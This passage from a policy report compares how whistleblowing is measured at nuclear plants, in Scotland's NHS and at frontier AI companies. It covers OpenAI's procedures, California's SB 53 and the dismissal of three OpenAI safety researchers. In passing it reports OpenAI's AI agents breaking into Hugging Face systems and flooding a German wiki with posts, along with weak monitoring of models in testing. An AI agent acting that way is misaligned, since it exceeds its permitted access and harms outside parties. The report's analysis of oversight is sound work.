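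The lost revenue also gave the NRC exceptional power. Several internal reports and earlier penalties had failed to change Millstone, and the company began a serious recovery only when it could not sell electricity without the NRC's consent. A hospital cannot close for two years while its managers improve how they respond to staff concerns. A regulator considering a similar third party for an AI company would need to decide what it could withhold from the company. Even at Millstone, the pressure weakened as each reactor restarted, although the company still had to show that it would behave well without that pressure.

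### How the NRC watches other plants

The NRC defines the goal as a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the agency and get a prompt response. Thompson (1997), in *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations*, proposed monitoring allegations as one indicator of whether each plant had such an environment. NRC staff had already looked more closely at the allegations from four plants, including Watts Bar in Tennessee.

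The agency also looks at claims of discrimination against people who raised concerns. When it believes that fear is silencing staff, it can send the owner a letter about a chilled work environment, asking how the owner will address it. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority about Watts Bar in 2016. The agency bases these letters on what inspectors learn at the plant, so it can send one even when few people have complained.

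Callan's caution about Millstone applies to any ranking of plants by allegations. Unfinished cases are also a problem for any such ranking, because retaliation complaints take the NRC longest to settle. Garde, who had followed the NRC's handling of these complaints for 15 years, told the commissioners that slow answers drove workers to Congress and the press.

For plants with more serious performance problems, the NRC has kept something closer to the Millstone approach. Under its 2025 inspection guidance, inspectors are to obtain reports of any safety culture assessments done by the company or a third party in the previous five years, and to send specialists to watch people at work. This inspection begins only after a plant's performance has slipped, so staff may already have been silent for years.

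## Scotland's NHS: a published list of required indicators

Since April 2021 every NHS board in Scotland has had to publish the same ten indicators each year on how it handles whistleblowing. This requirement is far lighter than the one the NRC placed on Millstone, but it covers a whole health service. The indicators also include investigators' conclusions, which England's national data on guardian cases never included.

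### The procedure and its ten indicators

The Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO) oversees the National Whistleblowing Standards, the rules for Scotland's NHS. A 2020 order created the post within the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *Annual Whistleblowing Report 2025-2026* (2026).

The Standards apply only to concerns in the public interest. NHS Grampian, a health board in the north-east, describes its test in its *Whistleblowing Report 2025*. The concern must be about a matter such as patient care, safety or fraud, and the reporter must want a result that helps patients, the public or staff in general. Complaints about the reporter's own job go to the personnel department.

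A qualifying concern normally starts at stage 1, where managers try to settle it within five working days. Complex concerns go to stage 2, an investigation that should take 20 working days unless senior leaders authorise an extension. A reporter unhappy with the stage 2 response can go to INWO, which is stage 3. Throughout, reporters can get advice and support from a confidential contact, the nearest Scottish equivalent of an English guardian. Grampian has 17 confidential contacts.

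The table shows the ten indicators, with national figures from INWO's *Assurance on NHS Boards’ Whistleblowing Reporting 2024-25* and Grampian's figures for the following year. Grampian's own table has the wrong year in its heading.

| Indicator | Scotland, 2024–25 | NHS Grampian, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement on learning and improvements | 91% of boards gave one | Given |
| 2. Statement on the experiences of those involved | 64% of boards gave one | Describes the support on offer |
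| 3. Statement on staff perceptions, awareness and training | 86% of boards gave one | 2% of staff trained |
| 4. Concerns received | 80 | 6 |
| 5. Share closed at stage 1 and at stage 2 | 22% and 78% | 0% and 100% |
| 6. Share upheld, partly upheld and not upheld (all stages) | 29%, 40% and 32% | 22%, 44% and 33% |
| 7. Average working days, stage 1 and stage 2 | 14 and 104 | No stage 1 cases; 160 |
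| 8. Share closed on time, stage 1 and stage 2 | 64% and 12% | No stage 1 cases; 0% |
| 9. Stage 1 concerns with an extension | | None |
| 10. Stage 2 concerns with an extension | | 100% |

Half of these indicators cover the procedure's stages and speed. None measures what confidential contacts do, so the figures provide evidence about how boards run the procedure but little about the intermediaries who help people use it.

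Boards review the data every quarter and publish an annual report, which should appear by the end of June, or September at the latest, according to INWO's *Good practice guidance for annual whistleblowing reporting*. Family doctors' practices and other contractors send their figures to the board. A practice with no concerns can skip the quarterly return but must still state at the end of the year that it had none.

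Boards must also record more than they publish. INWO's *The National Whistleblowing Standards Part 5* (2021) requires each file to show whether the reporter has already suffered detriment, what the investigation found about safety, and what the organisation did in response. Detriment is not among the ten indicators, although England published data on it.

### What the outcomes show

Boards received 106 concerns in 2021–22, 91 the next year, then 73 and 80. They closed 63 of the latest 80 within the year and upheld 43 of those 63 (68%) at least in part. That is well above the 44% at the median organisation in NAVEX's data on company hotlines, but the comparison is unfair to the hotlines because Scottish concerns are counted only after passing a screening test.

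The share not upheld fell from 54% in 2022–23 to 39% and then 32%. INWO sees this as a sign that the process is maturing and boards are applying the Standards more consistently. That may be right, but the share would also fall if boards were screening out more of the weaker concerns before they reached an investigator. With only about 60 closures a year, the latest drop could easily be chance. Some boards also failed to report outcomes in the earlier years.

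The share upheld does not show whether anyone fixed the problems. The statement on learning is supposed to cover this, but Grampian's has little detail. The board closed nine investigations in 2025–26, and one of the lessons it lists is "Workplace culture is being supported to ensure improvement." Boards have to be somewhat vague because they must not publish details that could identify the people involved. But INWO's guidance includes a model answer that is more specific without naming anyone. In it, an invented board reviews how one clinical area orders, stocks and administers medicines, and a group checks six months after each investigation whether managers have carried out the agreed actions. If boards published the share of action plans completed at that point, Scotland would have a national measure of whether speaking up leads to repairs, similar to Millstone's distinction between resolved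 and closed cases.

Speed is the weakest part of the results. Stage 2 investigations took an average of 75 working days in 2022–23, 114 in 2023–24 and 104 in 2024–25, against a timescale of 20. The Standards set no target for how many must finish on time, and INWO prefers thorough investigations to quick ones. Even so, 104 working days is nearly five months, a long time to leave a hazard in place if nobody deals with it until the investigation ends.

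### Four concerns per board

Scottish boards employ about 189,000 people, so the 80 concerns in 2024–25 are one for every 2,360 staff. Guardians in English trusts logged about one case for every 45 staff. These rates don't show how willing staff in each country are to speak up, because guardians count nearly everything people bring them, while Scottish boards count only what qualifies as whistleblowing. NHS NSS, which provides shared services to the other boards, received seven approaches through its helpline and confidential contacts in 2025–26, one of which became a whistleblowing concern. At NHS Ayrshire & Arran (2026), 12 concerns came through the speak-up service and three went to formal investigation.

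This leaves the average board with fewer than four concerns a year, so its count can change a lot from year to year by chance alone, as can the number of detriment cases at a single English trust. Percentages are even less stable. At Grampian, a different verdict on one case would have changed the share upheld by 11 percentage points. A single case can also distort an average. In an example from INWO's guidance, one slow investigation out of five raises the average time from 52 working days to 138. A median would be less easily distorted.

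Some boards recorded falls too large to dismiss. At Greater Glasgow and Clyde, the biggest board, concerns fell every year, from 29 in 2021–22 to 8 in 2024–25. Grampian's fell from 18 to 6 in 2025–26. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Grampian also counts concerns that came in the same way but did not qualify. These fell from 21 to 18, so the board does not appear to have simply moved concerns from one category to the other.

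The annual staff survey does not explain why. In the Scottish Government's *iMatter Health & Social Care Staff Experience Survey 2025*, Grampian and Greater Glasgow and Clyde both scored 79 out of 100 for confidence in raising concerns safely, the same as in 2024. The Scottish Ambulance Service had the lowest confidence of any board in 2024 but the most concerns per employee in 2024–25, with 14 from 5,875 staff. INWO warns in its rules that very low numbers may mean staff lack confidence in the process, but the ambulance figures show that high numbers can also come from a workforce with low confidence.

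### When nobody raises a concern

Five of the 22 boards received no concerns in 2024–25. INWO tells such boards to report this plainly and consider why. Six of the ten indicators do not apply to these boards, and they describe what they would do if they received a concern.

Healthcare Improvement Scotland has never had a whistleblowing concern, and its *Annual Whistleblowing Report* (2026) covers the fifth year without one. The board employs about 594 people, so at the national rate it would have expected between one and two concerns in five years. The chance of getting none would have been about one in four, so the lack of concerns is weak evidence of either contentment or fear among staff.

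It reports two formal grievances, monthly staff surveys and training figures instead of cases. More than 90% of staff had taken the basic whistleblowing course, but only 35% of managers had taken the managers' course. It also reports that its national survey scores rose from 74 to 78 for safety in raising concerns and from 68 to 72 for confidence in a response. It wrongly describes the 68 and 72 as percentages. Across Scotland, for example, a score of 79 meant that 71% agreed or strongly agreed and another 16% agreed slightly.

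Healthcare Improvement Scotland says staff often consider whistleblowing, talk to personnel, a union or the board's whistleblowing champion, and then choose a grievance because it fits the problem better. It regards this as the system working, and often it probably is. But some of this advice comes from the employer's own personnel department, and a grievance has no outcome indicator and no right of appeal to INWO. As a simple check, someone from another board could read a few of these grievances each year and judge whether any should have counted as whistleblowing. INWO suggests asking confidential contacts why people who seek their advice do not go on to raise a concern.

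### Complaints to the national officer

Scotland has a second set of figures that the boards do not produce, because reporters can ask INWO to review how a board handled their concern. According to INWO's *How do I find out who the confidential contacts in my organisation*, INWO can examine how the organisation handled the concern, the decisions it made, and how it treated the reporter and others involved.

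| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 133 | 177 |
| Complaints closed | 140 | 181 |
| Closed after investigation | 20 | 18 |
| Of those, upheld fully or in part | 80% | 72% |

These figures come from INWO's *2024-25 Complaints Statistics Published* (2025) and *2025-26 Complaints statistics*. Of the 18 investigations in 2025–26, INWO upheld ten complaints fully and three in part, rejected two, and stopped three because the parties had resolved the matter. It fully or partly upheld 87% of the 15 that reached a finding. This rate is not evidence that boards mishandle most concerns, because satisfied reporters have no reason to complain to INWO.

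Upheld complaints are more informative when compared with all the concerns that boards closed. In 2024–25 INWO upheld 16 complaints at least in part, while boards closed 63 concerns, a ratio of about one to four. The two groups don't match exactly, since INWO often decides a complaint long after the board has closed the concern. Still, the ratio suggests a good deal of faulty handling that the boards' own indicators could not reveal, and it leaves out people who raised concerns and had cause to complain but gave up.

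A decision about Grampian shows that the second source can identify failures that a board's own indicators do not show. Someone told the board that managers in one service were not listening to staff or acting on their concerns. The board investigated and sent a stage 2 response, so its own indicators would count the concern as closed. According to INWO's *Grampian NHS Board* (2025), the reporter was not satisfied, and INWO fully upheld the complaint. BBC News' *Watchdog says NHS Grampian did not tackle whistleblowing concerns* reports INWO's finding that the board had not addressed the concerns about speaking up or managed the associated risks. The board apologised.

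INWO also received more complaints than the boards counted concerns, 133 against 80 in the same year. At Millstone the opposite happened, and the company's programme received more concerns than the NRC did. INWO describes 44% of the 2025–26 complaints as premature, meaning that the person had not yet finished the local procedure, but its *Annual Report Statistics 2025-26* lists only 20 of the 181 closures as premature and 115 as advice. Presumably many people who received advice had also come too early. The figures don't show whether they then went back to their boards or gave up.

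The data are thinnest on harm to reporters. INWO classed 13 of the 181 cases it closed in 2025–26 as treatment of the individual. It investigated two of these, upholding one and stopping the other because the parties had resolved it. It closed another 16 about bullying and harassment without investigating any. Such small numbers do not show that retaliation is rare. INWO can look at unfair treatment only if the person first raised the original concern under the Standards. In one example it gives, an employee took a patient-safety concern to an outside regulator and suffered for it, and INWO could not help. That employee could still claim compensation at an employment tribunal, but neither the boards' figures nor INWO's would include the claim.

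### Duties to count in the EU and the UK

Other governments, including California in its frontier AI law, also require statistics on whistleblowing, but usually from the authorities that receive reports rather than from employers. Article 27 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to send the European Commission yearly figures, if available centrally, on the number of reports their authorities receive, the resulting investigations and proceedings, and their outcomes. Where known, member states must also include the estimated financial damage and the sums recovered.

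Money recovered is a sensible measure for fraud against public funds, but it is close to useless for safety, because a prevented accident leaves no money to recover. The article also covers only reports to authorities, so it leaves out everything staff tell an intermediary inside their own organisation.

Ireland, which has to follow the directive, has an authority that passes reports of wrongdoing to whichever body is best placed to deal with them, according to the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2025*. An annual return on the Office's website covers how many reports went on to further follow-up, and how many of those procedures began, closed and remained open. Four began, three closed and none remained open, which leaves one unexplained.

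The UK has a similar duty for "prescribed persons", the regulators and other bodies to which workers can report with legal protection. According to HMRC, the UK tax authority, regulations in force since April 2017 require them to report every year on the disclosures they receive. The Regulator of Social Housing's *Whistleblowing report 2024-25* (2025) gives four figures, none of which describes the people who reported: 36 disclosures received, 33 referred for closer consideration, 21 investigated, and none that led or contributed to regulatory action. There may have been no action because the allegations were unfounded, because landlords fixed the problems first, or because the regulator was too cautious.

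Screening affects these totals as it does Scotland's. Natural Resources Wales, the environmental body, treated seven of the 57 concerns in its *Annual whistleblowing and prescribed person report 2025-26* as potential whistleblowing. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, counted 546 disclosures in 2024–25, and notes that people who are not legally workers have no statutory protection but face many of the same personal risks. Neither the EU article nor the British regulations require an authority to find out whether people who reported suffered those harms. If a regulator investigated every report properly but everyone who made one lost their job, its compulsory statistics would not show the job losses.

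## What frontier AI companies disclose about internal reporting

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, do not appear to publish how many concerns their staff raise. Scottish health boards must publish that number, even when it is zero. Some AI companies have published their reporting procedures, which show whom a worker can tell and what the company promises to do next. A California law also requires the largest developers to report to their own directors every quarter, but outsiders do not see those reports.

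### Three levels of disclosure

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who speak up inside AI companies, rates how much six of those companies disclose. It also campaigns for them to disclose more, so it is not a neutral judge. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels:

- At level 0, the company states that it has a policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives a contact.
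- At level 1, it publishes the policy itself, so outsiders can check whom it protects, how the company investigates and how long each step should take.
- At level 2, it publishes results, such as how many reports it received and resolved, what it put right, and what share of reporters later left.

AIWI places OpenAI at level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI at level 0. The ratings cover only openness, not how companies treat people who report, so a company that punishes reporters could in principle reach level 2 by publishing proof of it.

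Anthropic's rating may be out of date. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that the company was about to publish a policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) confirms that it did. The policy covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. AIWI may have decided that a policy on one subject was not enough for level 1, but the text around its ratings still describes OpenAI as the only exception, so the ratings probably predate Anthropic's policy. Nothing seems to have changed at level 2 since AIWI wrote them.

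AIWI's rating of OpenAI is generous. AIWI's description of level 1 includes an appeals process and a clear statement that workers can enforce their rights individually, and it found neither in OpenAI's policy.

AIWI argues that publishing results is normal elsewhere, citing a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Its evidence that publishing a policy makes a company safer is weaker. It cites Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, but that study measured how many reports companies received, not whether outsiders could read their policies.

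Not every company welcomed the campaign. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

### What AI staff think of these channels

The evidence on trust is thin and comes from the same campaigners. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and found that a large share did not know about or did not understand their company's reporting system, but it gives no figures. It also quotes two answers from an anonymous survey. One respondent knew little about the procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The other expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather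 than dismissal.

AIWI is a whistleblower organisation, so the people who answered its survey probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do, and AIWI chose which answers to print. The quotations show that some AI staff distrust internal reporting channels, but not whether the share is 5% or 60%. An English hospital trust can look up the share among its own staff in the NHS Staff Survey.

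One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the company's training on internal whistleblowing. If staff elsewhere believe this happens at their company, training completion rates are a poor measure of awareness, because a low rate could mean that staff are afraid to show an interest.

AIWI also warns that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation, citing research that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure cannot support the warning unless we also know what share of all whistleblowers report internally. If 90% do, they would make up 90% of retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

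### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI published its first policy on internal reporting in October 2024, after a dispute over its exit agreements. According to The Information, departing employees had to promise not to disparage the company to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI later dropped that requirement. The first policy was three pages long. The version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January is 13 pages long and separates two kinds of concern.

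Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. A worker can report either one to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages and can use to exchange messages with anonymous reporters. After a report is made, the procedures for the two differ.

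| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No time given |
| Inquiry | Investigators gather documents and interview people | Compliance and subject experts review the concern; not a formal investigation |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information |
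| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | Word that the review has ended |
| Later check | Possible 30 to 45 days after closure, for retaliation, harassment and similar cases | None |

AIWI had complained that reporters heard nothing back, and it welcomed the new deadlines as addressing this. But the deadlines are all in the misconduct procedure, so a worker who reports a dangerous model isn't told when to expect a response.

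It can also be unclear which of the two procedures applies to a report. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. An engineer who reports that a team skipped a required test might therefore be due an update within 30 days only if the team skipped it on purpose.

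OpenAI has a reason for handling safety concerns differently. An investigator can establish that somebody forged an invoice, but informed people often disagree in their judgement of whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The drawback is that reviewers can conclude that the right people have considered the matter, even if they considered it badly.

Compliance tracks every concern, so it should be able to count total and anonymous reports and measure how long cases take to close, much as NAVEX does for its hotline clients. For misconduct, it could also count how many allegations investigators upheld. For safety concerns, the recorded outcome would show only whether Compliance escalated the concern, not whether the danger was resolved.

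OpenAI shares reports only with those who need to know. It may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations, and Compliance can take a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no commitment to give the board, staff or public regular totals of reports, although it acknowledged that OpenAI may do some of this in practice.

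The later check is of limited use for measuring retaliation. OpenAI says only that it "may" get in touch. If a case closes within 30 days, the last check comes at most 75 days after the report, and retaliation can happen later than that. Someone who raised a safety concern would not get the check unless they then complained of retaliation.

### Warnings that never reach Compliance

OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in research meetings and launch discussions, and to use Compliance when that fails or feels uncomfortable. This is sensible, since colleagues who understand a model can fix a problem faster than a compliance officer. But as a result, Compliance could receive almost no reports while staff are raising concerns every day.

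One serious warning at OpenAI seems to have bypassed Compliance. In July 2026, the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the letter, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If the two employees spoke only to executives, Compliance would not have received a report to record.

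OpenAI employees also took security concerns to top leaders and the board, starting before late 2022, according to five unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. One of the article's sources said that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security. If the move was a response to those early warnings, it took more than three and a half years. That delay would not appear in any measure that starts when Compliance opens a file.

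### Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's incident framework

A policy like Anthropic's would produce a count of alleged breaches of the company's own rules. That count could miss dangers that workers see but the rules do not mention. The company could also lower the count by relaxing its rules, even if staff and models behaved the same. Before the policy came out, Koch said he would look for a commitment to publish how often staff used the channel and what happened to their reports. Without that commitment, any figures would stay inside the company.

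In September 2026, OpenAI said it would publish a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public.

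Reports under such a framework would describe incidents, not the people who noticed them. They could include events that nobody inside the company had raised as a concern, which hotline figures never do. However, OpenAI would still decide which events to report, and the reports would not show how the company had treated an employee who gave an early warning.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, says in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the act's main reporting duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one such company from public information, OpenAI. Others may have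 qualified since.

A large frontier developer must give certain employees a reasonable way to report a catastrophic risk anonymously. It must update the reporter every month and tell its officers and directors every quarter what staff have reported and how it responded. A board that kept these quarterly summaries could see how long concerns stayed open, but not how many workers had concerns they did not report.

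In January 2026 AIWI could not find four of the law's requirements in OpenAI's policy:

- monthly updates;
- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- an annual notice to staff of their rights;
- a separate route for accusations against senior leaders.

OpenAI may meet all four in practice, but staff who do not know about the monthly update will not notice if it does not arrive.

The law limits what the channel can record. The channel is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI thinks a court may have to decide who they are. The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. AIWI praised OpenAI's policy for not restricting who can use its channel. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more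 than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An engineer who foresaw 40 deaths might have nothing to report under this definition unless the company had also broken the law.

Staff may also doubt that the channel is safe. The law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if few people knew the facts. Covered employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they have a legal claim against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, which is a stricter test. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for companies of this size, although a worker who sues can win damages.

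#### The Attorney General's annual report

Covered employees can also report to California's Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The first was not yet due at the end of November 2026 and had not appeared.

It will be the first official count of whistleblowing about frontier AI in the United States, but it will cover only a small part of what staff raise. It will leave out reports that stay in a company's internal channel, which could be most of them. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had first tried to raise the matter internally. The count will also leave out reports to federal authorities and most of what contractors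 and other uncovered workers know.

The report also does not have to show whether anyone removed the danger or punished the reporter. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if a company has created a risk without breaking the law. A reporter's warning could therefore count as reviewed even if no one acted on it.

The Attorney General will probably receive few reports and, like a small ombuds office, may have to publish little more than the total to avoid identifying reporters. A total of zero would be as ambiguous as it is for a Scottish health board, particularly because staff may not trust a state channel that LawAI notes is not required to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality.

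### The federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. The bill would ban retaliation nationwide against people who report AI dangers or violations, and let them complain to the Department of Labor and then sue. It would not require companies or agencies to publish any data. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not passed it, and at the end of October the House Democrats were still asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers. Transformer had already thought new federal protections unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI.

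If the bill passed, complaints to the department would also provide a count of alleged retaliation, but only among people willing to bring a case against their employer.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

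OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' republication of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In September, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

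Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's side. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They added that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The leaders did not say what information was involved, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

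The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts and interviews. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI gave some access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks.

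| Researcher | Concern raised before dismissal | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | People are losing the ability to monitor how AI models reason | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details first |
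| Wang | AI development is moving too fast | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by accident, on access she had asked OpenAI to remove, and reported it within minutes |

Wang's case is particularly unclear, because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak describes what he heard, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a similar post by Balesni. Balesni called the firings "pretextual". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him saying he believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

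Critics soon took the researchers' side. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the House letter, had already said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. His letter asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Neither Casar nor Koch is neutral, since Casar had just proposed legislation to pause advanced AI development and Koch's organisation campaigns on whistleblowing.

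Some evidence favours OpenAI. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and the company did not dismiss them all. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is otherwise critical of the company, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise OpenAI in public. The company also has real secrets to protect. On 13 October the Justice Department said federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

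But the three were more prominent than most of the signatories, and OpenAI has published no evidence of what they did. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, or whether the same one is right for all three.

### Counting the dismissals

The two sides disagree about whether the researchers' dealings with outsiders counted as speaking up. OpenAI's policy protects staff who report to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress. METR and Redwood are nonprofits, so conversations with them are not obviously covered. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI could therefore treat a researcher's Signal message to an outside evaluator as misconduct even if she considered it a safety warning.

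The researchers also raised concerns inside the company, which OpenAI's policy does protect. The dispute on that point is whether they were dismissed for raising those concerns, since a company may lawfully dismiss someone who has spoken up for another reason, unrelated to the report.

A retaliation or detriment statistic has to resolve both questions with a rule, and different rules give different answers.

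| Rule | What it would record |
|---|---|
| The reporter believes they suffered for speaking up, as for English guardians | 3 cases, if all three told the intermediary |
| The employer's investigators uphold the claim, as for US hotlines | 0, unless OpenAI's own investigators contradicted its research leaders |
| The Attorney General has reviewed a report from a covered employee | 0, unless one of the three wrote to the office, and then a report, not a dismissal |

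OpenAI's research leaders wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", which amounts to a dismissal rate of zero. If Compliance had received 60 safety concerns that year (a hypothetical number), counting the three dismissals would make the rate 5%. If there were 600 concerns in all, including those staff raised in meetings, the rate would be 0.5%.

A lawsuit would not settle the dispute, whichever side won, because a verdict on three people would be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats everyone else who raises concerns. Earlier cases do not settle it either. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An outsider could count four acts of retaliation in 30 months or none, and to calculate a rate would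 still need to know how many people raised concerns and kept their jobs.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, the number of retaliation cases could fall next year simply because fewer people speak up.

### What staff may tell outside evaluators

The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has published some rules of this kind. In October it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and it told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Anthropic employees therefore know in advance that they can't discuss the design of a new model with METR staff.

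In September Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI similar access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi calls these agreements a retreat from that promise. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will talk to researchers there, so they may hear concerns that never reach Compliance.

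Apollo's terms limit how much of this the public can learn. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what the employees said.

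## Data a regulator could require from an AI company's intermediary

The California Attorney General's annual report will not show whether intermediaries inside AI companies get hazards fixed or protect the people who report them. To find out, a regulator would have to tell companies exactly what to record, because companies that choose their own measures produce figures nobody can compare.

### What existing guidance covers

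ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), is a voluntary standard for organisations of any kind. Its clause on indicators leaves much to the organisation. According to *Does your whistleblowing programme actually work?*, a guide from Speeki, a vendor in this field, the organisation decides what to monitor, who should do it, how and when, and then evaluates itself against the metrics it has chosen. ISO defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the results it planned, so a company that planned only to open a hotline could call the hotline effective once it was running.

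The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, advises companies to acknowledge a report, typically within seven days, and to tell the reporter what steps they have taken, typically within three months (ICC, 2022). It also encourages them to publish general statistics, but doesn't say which, and to consider commissioning periodic audits.

The most detailed guidance is *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, published by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. In it, Nowers and Terracol (2025) set out 74 indicators and suggest that regulators use them to write questionnaires for the organisations they oversee. Earlier lists were much shorter. Maslen (2023) describes one with six measures, including the number of cases, the time they took and the money recovered, in *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing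 mechanisms*.

Nowers and Terracol avoid two common counting errors. They treat repeated reports by one person about the same wrongdoing as a single report, and they separate cases in which investigators found nothing wrong from cases with too little evidence to decide. But they combine those two results for retaliation complaints, even though retaliation is especially hard to prove. Their indicators also leave out how serious a concern was, how many people the system covered, and whether anyone had warned of an accident before it happened.

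### Seven measures adapted from the guidance

The measures in this table start from the guidance, but the exact definitions are this report's own.

| Measure | Definition and denominator | What it would show | How a company could game it |
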